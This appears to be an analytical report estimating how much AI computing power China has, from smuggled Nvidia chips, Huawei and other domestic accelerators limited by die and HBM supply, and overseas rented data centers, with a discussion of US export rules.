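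The estimate's weak point is the upper end of its volume range. In the paper's tally of news reports, sellers averaged about 200 chips a year. At that rate, 75 sellers would sell 15,000 chips a year, about a tenth of the final estimate. Grunewald and Fist use 200 as the bottom of their range because reporters also described single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the largest sellers may avoid publicity. Both reasons are sensible, but most of the estimated volume therefore comes from big sellers whom journalists have seldom observed.

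Online listings offer a rough check. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers with restricted chips and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 GPUs in the server listings and 400 in the card listings. If every listing matched these averages, about 98,000 GPUs were for sale in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Some listings may be fake, and several sellers may be advertising the same chips.

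Prices and delivery times also suggest that chips were not scarce in 2024. Grunewald and Fist report that smuggled chips cost little more than chips sold legally in the United States and arrived within weeks. This evidence fits a large flow better than a small one, but it is too imprecise to show whether the total was 100,000 chips or 300,000.

### Combining the two estimates

The combined median of 660,000 H100e is higher than 615,000, the simple average of 530,000 and 700,000, because the model averages random draws from the two distributions and both have long upper tails. Epoch AI gives more weight to the diversion estimate, which is the lower of the two, but this only partly offsets the effect of the tails.

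For example, suppose each of two estimates is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9, so both have a median of 2. There are nine equally likely pairs, and their averages are 1, 1.5, 1.5, 2, 5, 5, 5.5, 5.5 and 9. The median of these averages is 5, because five of the nine pairs include a 9, which raises their average to at least 5.

Averaging also narrows the interval. The top of the combined interval is about 5.5 times the bottom, compared with 9 times for diversion and 10 times for resale. This narrowing would be justified if the errors in the two estimates were unrelated, but some of the evidence overlaps. Both estimates include five of the same alleged cases, and Epoch AI notes that the chips in the Financial Times report may include some from the Supermicro case. It seems fairer to treat the two estimates as rival answers, which gives a 90% interval of roughly 200,000 to 2 million H100e.

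### How independent are the three estimates?

The estimates by Grunewald and Fist, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI are fairly close. The table gives medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Period and unit | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000), Grunewald and Fist | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000), ChinaTalk | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
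| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000), Grunewald and Fist | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025, H100e | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Both years, H100e | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million), ChinaTalk | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Part of the difference comes from the assumed mix of chips. For 2024, Grunewald and Fist assume that about two-thirds were H100s and H200s and the rest older A100s, while Epoch AI puts the share of H100s and H200s at 83%. ChinaTalk takes Grunewald and Fist's rounded figure of 140,000 chips and counts each as one H100e. If it had used their mix too, its total for 2024 and 2025 would be about 415,000 H100e instead of 452,000. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 30% more chips than ChinaTalk. It also assumes that about half were Blackwells, which makes its figure for computing power per chip nearly 20% higher.

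The agreement among these estimates is weak confirmation. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024, and its 2025 simulation has a similar design. Epoch AI took its 2024 seller count and its general range of volumes from the same CNAS paper. All three rely on the same few newspaper investigations. If those reporters misjudged the size of the market, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. The main new evidence in Epoch AI's model is its list of cases, and ChinaTalk used the largest of them too.

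The Supermicro indictment shows how sensitive the estimates are to a single case. Before the news, ChinaTalk's simulation gave a median of 240,000 H100e for 2025. ChinaTalk then raised its lower bound on smuggling, and the median rose 30% to 312,000. A new case should not always raise an estimate this much, because a model that allows for undetected smuggling already includes some chips from unknown cases, and an indictment may only reveal some of those. The top of ChinaTalk's 90% interval for 2025 is only about three times the bottom, which is surprisingly narrow for an estimate that one news story could move so far.

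Grunewald and Fist revised their estimate more. In October 2023, their median forecast for 2024 was 12,500 smuggled chips. Their later median for that year was 11 times as high, but they still gave only a 20% chance that a few large buyers were diverting chips alongside the many small sellers. Large buyers now account for most of the alleged total, so the CNAS figure for 2024 may be too low.

Replacing ChinaTalk's figure with Epoch AI's would raise the estimated in-country stock at the end of 2025 from 1.8 million to about 2.0 million H100e. None of the three estimates covers 2026. Epoch AI suggests that smuggling may have slowed since then because several large operations were exposed, but there is no published figure.

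### Trade and procurement records

Customs data provide a check that does not depend on journalists or prosecutors. Every shipment from Malaysia to China should appear as an export in Malaysian records and as an import in Chinese ones. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion gap. Someone breaking US export law has a reason to hide the destination when the goods leave Malaysia, but less reason to hide the goods from Chinese customs, because selling the chips is legal in China.

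Differences in how countries record trade can explain part of the gap. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next. China may therefore record a Malaysian-made server shipped through Hong Kong as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia records it as an export to Hong Kong. Import values also usually include freight and insurance. Epoch AI says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling.

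If the whole gap consists of smuggled AI servers, it represents about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100e, at the price and mix assumed for Supermicro. At the higher black-market price implied by the Financial Times report, it represents about 140,000 H100e. Both figures are well below 660,000, but they cover only one country. Adding either figure to the alleged cases could count the same servers twice.

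Shipments into Malaysia are less informative. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems there in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Malaysia was building large data centers at the time, so the growth could reflect local use, onward shipment or both. That one month's exports were worth almost half as much as all the servers China recorded from Malaysia in two years, which suggests much of the equipment stayed in Malaysia or went elsewhere.

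Procurement records show individual purchases, but only a very small number of them. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. At the universities' average price of about $30,000 a chip, those shipments would contain about 450 chips.

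These total about 500 chips, roughly 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the flow, because it counted only chips that documents mention explicitly and searched only six months of government records. Private companies, which probably buy most of the chips, do not have to publish their purchases. The records are good evidence that restricted chips were still reaching Chinese institutions in late 2025, but they are almost no help in determining whether the total is 200,000 or a million.

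### Planned data centers, official counts and denials

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in the deserts of western China. Its reporters drew on investment approvals, tender documents and company filings. If all the chips were H100s or H200s, they would amount to 115,000 H100e, about a quarter of ChinaTalk's estimate of the smuggled total.

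The documents described plans and did not establish that the companies had the chips. A developer may describe an ambitious project to win land, power or subsidies before it has found a supplier. If the chips arrived, any estimate of total smuggling already includes them, so adding 115,000 to Epoch AI's median would count them twice. The plans suggest that the developers expected to be able to buy restricted chips in large numbers.

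US officials who spoke to Bloomberg thought only about 25,000 banned Nvidia chips were in China. That is hard to reconcile with the allegations prosecutors have made since. At Epoch AI's assumed price, even the lower figure for the Supermicro case, $1.25 billion, would buy 40,000 chips, though some may have arrived after the officials formed their view. The officials may also have counted only chips for which they had direct evidence, rather than estimating the total.

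Nvidia told the Financial Times that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, used the same words, and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the company for evidence to support them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*. The statement looks much weaker after the guilty pleas in the Hao Global and Supermicro cases. It also described only what Nvidia had found and gave no estimate of how many chips had gone to China. Nvidia's inspections did produce one useful number, the 86,000 GPUs that its staff catalogued at Megaspeed. The claim that 50,000 are unaccounted for depends on that count.

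## Factory output: Huawei and the other Chinese chipmakers

Chinese-made accelerators are the largest part of the stock inside China. ChinaTalk estimates that they made up half of that stock at the end of 2025, or about 904,000 H100e, and that Huawei made more than three-quarters of that amount. Huawei does not publish how many Ascend chips it makes, so researchers estimate the number mainly from the parts Huawei could obtain.

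### Counting parts

To finish an accelerator, a packaging plant mounts logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and stacks of HBM on a common base. Some of the assemblies fail, and good parts are lost with them. A maker's scarcer component limits its output, so it cannot finish more chips than the smaller of these two numbers:

usable dies ÷ dies per chip × packaging yield

memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip × packaging yield

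The packaging yield is the share of assemblies that work. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's most powerful chip in 2025, has two logic dies and eight memory stacks of 16 gigabytes each. The older 910B has one die and four stacks.

The table applies the memory limit to three quantities of HBM from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

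| HBM supply | Stacks | 910Cs with no losses | At 80% packaging yield | At 70% packaging yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All foreign HBM that China bought | 13 million | 1,625,000 | 1,300,000 | 1,138,000 |
| Samsung's sales in the last month before US controls | 7 million | 875,000 | 700,000 | 613,000 |
| Forecast output of the Chinese maker CXMT in 2026 | 2 million | 250,000 | 200,000 | 175,000 |

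The limit of roughly 600,000 chips comes from a single burst of buying in December 2024, while the limit of roughly 175,000 comes from a year of expected Chinese production, so the two are not competing estimates.

Patel and colleagues estimate that 13 million HBM stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, and 2 million stacks for 250,000 to 300,000. These estimates allow for no packaging losses, and 300,000 chips would need 2.4 million stacks even without any. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of chips survive packaging. If only 70% did, output would be an eighth lower.

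### Dies from Taiwan

US rules bar the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Huawei, but Huawei got around them by buying through intermediaries. According to Epoch AI, Huawei used a company called Sophgo to buy about $500 million of TSMC wafers, the silicon discs that hold the dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies this way. TSMC maintains that it complied with the rules, and Epoch AI reports that TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the authorities.

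These dies could account for every Ascend 910B and 910C that Huawei had finished by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, which contain 1.9 million dies. At an 80% packaging yield, Huawei would have used about 2.4 million dies to make them.

McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) analysis, suspects that TSMC made most or even all of them. Patel and colleagues think that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, also made some. They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, though many of the dies would have to wait for memory. Both accounts could be largely right if Huawei used TSMC's dies first and entered 2026 with a stock of SMIC's.

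SMIC's yields are poor, but it has enough capacity to make up for them. A standard wafer holds about 80 of the 910C's dies, which are roughly 665 square millimetres each. If 30% work, 10,000 wafers a month produce 2.9 million good dies a year, enough for 1.4 million 910Cs at two dies each, before packaging losses. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's total capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 a month at the end of 2026. SMIC also needs that capacity for phone processors and other companies' chips, but Huawei could take a quarter of it and still have more dies than it had memory for.

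### Memory from South Korea

On 2 December 2024 the US government announced controls on the sale of HBM to China, with full compliance due on 31 December. Between those dates, Chinese buyers bought 7 million stacks from Samsung. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* values these stacks at more than $1 billion. In all, Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sold 11.4 million stacks directly to China. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million.

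Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, which contain 6.1 million stacks. At an 80% packaging yield, it would have used 7.6 million. Epoch AI calculates that this left 2.8 million at the start of 2026, which would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same yield.

Epoch AI raises this to 430,000 because it thinks Huawei also used smuggled memory in 2025 and so saved part of its stockpile. The evidence for the smuggling is thin. Two distributors of Samsung memory, CoAsia and Faraday, had unusually high revenue, and analysts suspect they were selling restricted HBM to China. Epoch AI estimates the amount of memory by dividing the excess revenue by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues believe this channel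 closed after they exposed it.

The assumed price may also be too low. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) says HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels. If the smugglers charged $45 per gigabyte instead of $15, the same revenue would correspond to a third as much memory, enough for 50,000 extra chips instead of 150,000.

### How many Ascends by the end of 2025?

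Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. The total of 1.31 million is close to ChinaTalk's 1.25 million, but the two estimates are not independent because ChinaTalk's Huawei figures come from Epoch AI, which uses SemiAnalysis's data for several inputs.

Other estimates were far lower. Epoch AI's own article of July 2025 cited a report that Huawei made 200,000 910Bs in 2024 and was aiming for 400,000 chips in 2025. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make only 200,000 AI chips that year. These figures are hard to reconcile with the known stockpiles of dies and memory, which would have supported several times as many chips.

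Huawei said in September 2026 that more than 1,000 of its 910C "supernodes" were in use, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A supernode is a group of chips with fast links that allow them to work as one machine. If each has the usual 384 chips, they contain more than 384,000 910Cs in total. This is a minimum, because it excludes any 910Cs in other kinds of server. It supports a count in the hundreds of thousands but is not enough to confirm 650,000, especially as Huawei installed some of the supernodes in 2026.

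Revenue suggests a lower count. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei's AI processors brought in $7.5 billion in 2025, or about $9,300 for each of 805,000 chips. Yet Epoch AI puts the price of the older and weaker 910B at around $16,000. At that price, the revenue would cover only about 470,000 chips.

Huawei may give large customers steep discounts, keep many chips for its own cloud business, or have finished chips in 2025 that customers didn't pay for until 2026. The unit count may also be too high. If Huawei made 470,000 chips in 2025 with the same mix of models, the estimate for all Chinese-made accelerators would fall by about 230,000 H100e to roughly 670,000, which is still within ChinaTalk's 90% interval of 560,000 to 1.1 million.

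### The other makers

About ten smaller Chinese companies also design accelerators. ChinaTalk bases its counts for them largely on company reports.

| Maker | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 0.77 | 499,000 |
| Huawei, Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 0.34 | 202,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 0.15 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 0.26 | 44,000 |
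| Hygon | 160,000 | 0.17 | 26,600 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 0.13 | 25,800 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 0.19 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 0.18 | 9,600 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 0.24 | 6,100 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 0.15 | 3,800 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 0.19 | 2,300 |
| Total | 2,445,000 | | 904,000 |

Huawei made about half of the chips, but its chips account for 78% of the computing power. The other chipmakers' chips average 0.17 H100e each, slightly more than an H20.

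The counts for Iluvatar, Moore Threads and Enflame stop around mid-2025, so the total leaves out some of that year's production. ChinaTalk also omits Tsingmicro and Sunrise, which have each shipped at least 10,000 chips, because it could not find their specifications. At the average of 0.17 H100e per chip, 20,000 chips would add only 3,400 H100e.

### From paper speed to real speed

The conversion to H100e matters more than the missing companies, and the 910C's conversion matters most because that chip supplies 55% of the total. The 910C has no native 8-bit floating-point mode, so its rating is based on its 16-bit speed of 752 trillion operations a second, or 76% of the H100's 989 trillion.

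In tests by DeepSeek, the 910C achieved about 60% of the H100's performance. At 0.60 H100e each, 650,000 of them equal 390,000 H100e instead of 499,000. The figure would be lower still for training in 8-bit floating point, because the H100 runs twice as fast in that format as in 16-bit, while the 910C runs no faster. Each 910C would then have only 0.38 of the H100's 8-bit speed. The 650,000 chips would equal 247,000 H100e, and all Chinese-made chips together would equal about 650,000 H100e.

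Software problems can make Huawei's chips less useful than any of these ratios suggest. Epoch AI recounts that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Ascends have worked better for serving models. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's engineers worked with DeepSeek before it released V4 in April 2026, and that DeepSeek now runs the model on Ascends.

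ChinaTalk's interval reflects some of this, since it extends much further below the central estimate than above it. 904,000 H100e is a reasonable estimate of the chips' theoretical performance, but the performance they can deliver in training seems closer to roughly 650,000 to 800,000.

### The Ascend 950 and output in 2026

Huawei's new chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, does less arithmetic per second than the 910C. It performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 0.5 H100e. It performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, about equal to the H100's 8-bit speed, which may be why some reports rank it alongside the H100.

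The likely reason for the step back is yield. Defects are scattered across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone processors measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect density, about 18% of the 910C's dies would work, compared with 35% of the 950's, which measure about 400 square millimetres. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get three to four times as many working dies from each one. SMIC's actual yields may differ, but smaller dies would still have an advantage, which matters more now that Huawei can no longer count on TSMC.

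The 950 comes in two versions. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory, probably similar to the cheaper kind found in phones rather than HBM. Its memory bandwidth is only 1.6 terabytes a second, half that of the 910C, so it is better at processing long prompts than at generating answers. The 950DT uses the same dies with memory that runs at 4 terabytes a second, and Huawei intends it for training as well.

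Epoch AI estimates 2026 production by working out how many chips each source of memory could support. The H100e figures in the table follow from the chips' specifications.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 327,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
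| Total | | 1,500,000 | 867,000 |

Epoch AI's published total is 880,000 H100e, close to the sum in the table. By this estimate, Huawei made more computing power in 2026 than in the two previous years combined, and its cumulative output will reach about 1.6 million H100e by the end of the year.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026. They were close to right about chips with HBM, since Epoch AI's estimate includes only 750,000 of them. They dismissed other kinds of memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei built a chip around one of these, and that chip makes up half of Huawei's estimated output.

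The estimate still depends heavily on plans. The 750,000 950PRs are Huawei's reported production target, and the Wall Street Journal report that Epoch AI cites gives Huawei's expected shipments. Tom's Hardware says full-scale shipments would begin only in the second half of the year. It also cites an estimate by the bank JP Morgan that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC. At that pace, wafers that SMIC started after April would not become finished chips until 2027.

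Huawei expected about $12 billion of AI chip revenue for the year, based on orders it had already received. If it ships 1.5 million chips, that is $8,000 each, even less than in 2025. But Reuters reports that Huawei and three other Chinese makers have raised prices by 20% to 50%, so either the revenue forecast is out of date or Huawei will ship fewer than 1.5 million chips.

### How far Chinese memory can replace the stockpile

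Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign HBM in 2026. Its main replacement supplier is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of conventional computer memory. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that CXMT devoted about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. They expect HBM wafers to reach nearly 30,000 a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

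Those are year-end rates, and Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an accelerator. Much of the growth in 2026 will therefore add to accelerator output only in 2027. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of the output of XMC, a smaller maker. That supply would be enough for the 240,000 950DTs in the table.

CXMT also has less reason to hurry into HBM because conventional memory is scarce worldwide and, Wang and colleagues report, now earns higher margins. They expect the growth in HBM to come partly from government pressure.

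More recent reports suggest that 240,000 is optimistic. In October 2026, Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips* reported that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70% at the South Korean market leader, SK Hynix. HBM3E accounts for most of the world's HBM revenue. CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months, but Huawei will have to compete for the memory because T-Head and Cambricon are testing it for their own chips. An earlier type, HBM3, was also late, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*.

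*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 25 November 2026) reported that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. The memory could come from CXMT, smugglers or an unidentified supplier.

Some 950DTs certainly exist. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that the first cluster built on them began operating in southern China in November. The cluster cost 1 billion yuan, or about $150 million. At Epoch AI's assumed price of around $20,000 a chip, that would buy no more than 7,500 chips.

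Even if none of the 240,000 are produced in 2026, the year's total would fall only from 880,000 to about 760,000 H100e. The larger problem is that Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM for 910Cs will be gone in 2027. Huawei would then need about 650,000 additional 950s just to replace the computing power of the 430,000 910Cs it could make in 2026.

### Huawei against Nvidia

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, worth 23 million H100e. Huawei's output, at 880,000 H100e, would be 3.8% of that. Nvidia would ship about four times as many chips as Huawei, each with nearly seven times the computing power. If Huawei's output were at the top of Epoch AI's confidence interval and Nvidia's at the bottom, Huawei's would still be only 6% of Nvidia's.

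Huawei compares somewhat better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth. Its 1.5 million chips can together read as much data per second as 1.15 million H100s, or between 5% and 6% of the figure that Epoch AI's comparison implies for Nvidia. Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM, 240,000 950DTs, have only about 0.5% of Nvidia's computing power.

McGuire reached similar shares with a different method in December 2025. He used public production estimates as his median case and doubled them for his aggressive case.

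| Year | McGuire, median case | McGuire, aggressive case | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 chips | 800,000 chips | 800,000 chips |
| 2026 | 1 million chips | 2 million chips | 1.5 million chips |
| 2027 | 2 million chips | 4 million chips | no figure |
| Share of Nvidia's computing power, 2026 | under 3% | about 4% | under 4% |

McGuire's median estimate for 2025 now looks far too low, since Epoch AI's central estimate equals an assumption he considered very aggressive. His conclusion still holds because Nvidia's lead is so large that doubling Huawei's output barely narrows it. He projects that Huawei's share will fall to between 1% and 2% in 2027 as Nvidia's chips improve faster.

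### The case for faster growth

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated Huawei, which is one reason to expect it to make more chips than these projections suggest. The reported figure for 2024 was 200,000 chips, but the total was 507,000. The Commerce Department's figure for 2025 was also 200,000, and the total was about 800,000. However, much of the additional output depended on foreign dies and memory, which Huawei cannot easily buy again. The 950PR is stronger evidence that output could exceed the projections, because Huawei designed it around parts that China can probably make in large numbers.

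China's capacity to make logic dies is also growing quickly. Tom's Hardware reports a plan to expand production of advanced chips fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and two new plants for Huawei alone could eventually exceed SMIC's current output of comparable chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that, with unlimited memory, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. If CXMT solves its yield problems, or if Huawei puts cheaper memory in more of its chips, output could rise much faster than it has so far.

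Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026) reports that Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960DT, will arrive in the first quarter of 2027, well ahead of the original schedule. But 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, reports that Huawei cut its largest 960 supernode from 15,488 chips to 4,096, which experts attribute to shortages of manufacturing capacity and HBM. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said production was too limited to meet demand even within China.

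Epoch AI projects that Huawei will make about 1 million H100e in 2028 if it has only Chinese HBM, roughly 1% of Nvidia's expected output that year. It also considers a much more favourable case for 2030, in which Chinese companies process 2 million memory wafers a month and devote 30% of them to HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but seven to ten times the stock that ChinaTalk counted in China at the end of 2025.

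## Overseas data centers: chips used without being held in China

An engineer in Beijing can run a job over the internet on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without the chips ever entering China. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese organisations could use about 1,026,000 H100e abroad at the end of 2025, more than its figure for all Chinese-made accelerators, but it calls this estimate "the mother of all uncertainties".

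Other researchers leave these chips out because they count by owner. In Epoch AI's data, for example, a B200 that Oracle owns and ByteDance uses appears under Oracle, and one that a small Malaysian cloud company owns appears under "Other". Counting by owner makes sense for estimating what China would have left if foreign suppliers cut it off, but it is a poor guide to which models Chinese companies can train today, since several of them train abroad. Including chips abroad raises ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million H100e by 57%.

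### How ChinaTalk reaches a million

ChinaTalk lists overseas sites that have Chinese users and gives each one a range of possible sizes. Its simulation draws a random size for each site, adds the sizes up, and multiplies the total by a factor to account for undiscovered rentals. Repeating this many times gives a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e.

The evidence is better for some sites than for others. The range for INF Tech, a Chinese AI company, is narrow because its number of GPUs is confirmed. ChinaTalk had to allow for a range of sizes for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia, and for data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, where it used tender documents and other reports. The largest source of uncertainty is a cluster that ByteDance uses with Oracle, an American cloud company, in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

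In one forecast, the two companies' largest joint cluster, presumably the one in Johor, reaches about 250,000 B300-equivalents. At 2.3 to 2.5 H100e each, that is 575,000 to 625,000 H100e, more than half of ChinaTalk's median for the whole world. But the cluster was still growing. If a third of the chips were running at the end of 2025, the site contributed about 200,000 H100e, and counting it as complete would overstate its contribution by about 400,000 H100e.

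The multiplier matters about as much. If the known sites come to 700,000 H100e, a multiplier of 1.2 gives a total of 840,000 and a multiplier of 2 gives 1.4 million. There is little evidence for choosing between them. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves companies headquartered in China, and none gave a figure. It has also heard many accounts of Chinese customers pressing smaller GPU-rental companies for capacity, but it does not know how many of those companies agreed.

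Some chips could also be counted twice in the national total. Megaspeed, for example, sells Chinese customers computing power from Southeast Asia, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites would be about 190,000 H100e at Epoch AI's conversion rate. They belong in the overseas count to the extent that Chinese customers use them. The other 50,000 that Megaspeed imported are already in the upper part of Epoch AI's range for smuggling. Treating all 136,000 as overseas capacity and then adding the smuggling estimate may count those 50,000 twice.

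### From 670,000 to 9 million

Cassia King's May 2026 post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The lower bound is based on rentals that journalists have reported. The upper bound starts from all the advanced chips sold worldwide and subtracts those that Chinese customers could not be renting.

| Step | H100e remaining |
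|---|---|
| Chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 million |
| After removing sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services | 16 million |
| After removing chips set aside for leading American AI developers | 11 million |
| After sorting through Epoch AI's "Other" category | 9 million |

The 9 million is the supply available for rent. Chinese companies could use all of it only if nobody else in the world rented a chip, so it is an upper limit rather than an estimate of how much they rent. It can still be used to check the other figures. Chinese customers would need about 7% of the rentable supply to reach King's lower bound and about 11% to reach ChinaTalk's median, and neither share seems implausible.

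King thinks the true number is probably close to 670,000, if the reports are accurate. A sum of reported deals would normally be too low because some deals go unreported, but news reports also tend to give the number of chips a site will hold when it is finished, which pushes the sum up. ChinaTalk's median is about one and a half times King's figure, and a moderate allowance for undiscovered rentals could explain the gap. The two estimates rely on much of the same reporting, so their closeness is only weak evidence that they are right. A fair central estimate for the end of 2025 seems to be between 700,000 and 1 million H100e.

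King also writes that ChinaTalk's one million H100e would increase China's computing power by at least 80%, rather than 57%. That implies a stock inside China of no more than about 1.3 million H100e, well below ChinaTalk's 1.8 million.

### What ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent use abroad

Tencent has the best-documented contract. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that in December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. At 2.3 H100e each, those chips come to about 35,000 H100e. The price is $80,000 a chip, more than twice the per-chip cost of the servers in the Supermicro case, but rent also has to cover electricity, the building and the provider's profit.

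ByteDance has the Johor cluster, and ChinaTalk cites Wall Street Journal reporting that it also works with Nvidia through a company called Aolani Cloud. Alibaba's capacity is harder to estimate. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian group YTL. The Carnegie Endowment says that ByteDance and Alibaba have both used chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models.

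Tencent's Japanese contract is about 3% of ChinaTalk's median estimate of a million. Most of that estimate therefore depends on the assumed size of Johor's data centers, on other sites without published chip counts, and on the multiplier.

Chinese companies may also own advanced chips abroad. Quartz (2026) describes a dispute over whether their foreign subsidiaries bought Blackwell chips without the required licences after May 2025, when the US government stopped enforcing a broader rule on chip exports. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance saying that subsidiaries of Chinese companies had needed a licence all along. But according to Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, the guidance let genuine data center operators keep using the chips they already had. These chips should count as accessible compute, but there is no good public count of them.

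### The November 2026 rule

The remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, applies when a supplier knows that its chips will be used to serve Chinese companies on a large scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) treats foreign subsidiaries of Chinese parent companies the same way. It also covers Macau and the other countries under US arms embargoes.

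The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 330 B200s, and Tencent's Japanese contract is 45 times that size. Garcia Herrero (2026) concludes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the threshold covers almost any AI data center. Splitting a large cluster among several buildings does not avoid the threshold, because linked data centers count together. A Chinese company could perhaps still rent many small, unconnected sites, which would be adequate for serving users but not for a large training run.

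BIS will consider licence applications case by case, and the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a social media user sees next. ByteDance could therefore keep some foreign chips for TikTok. GPUs that rank videos can often train language models too, so enforcing the exemption's limits would require checking what the chips are used for.

A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Oracle could therefore keep shipping chips to Johor for other customers, but would need a licence to supply ByteDance there above the threshold.

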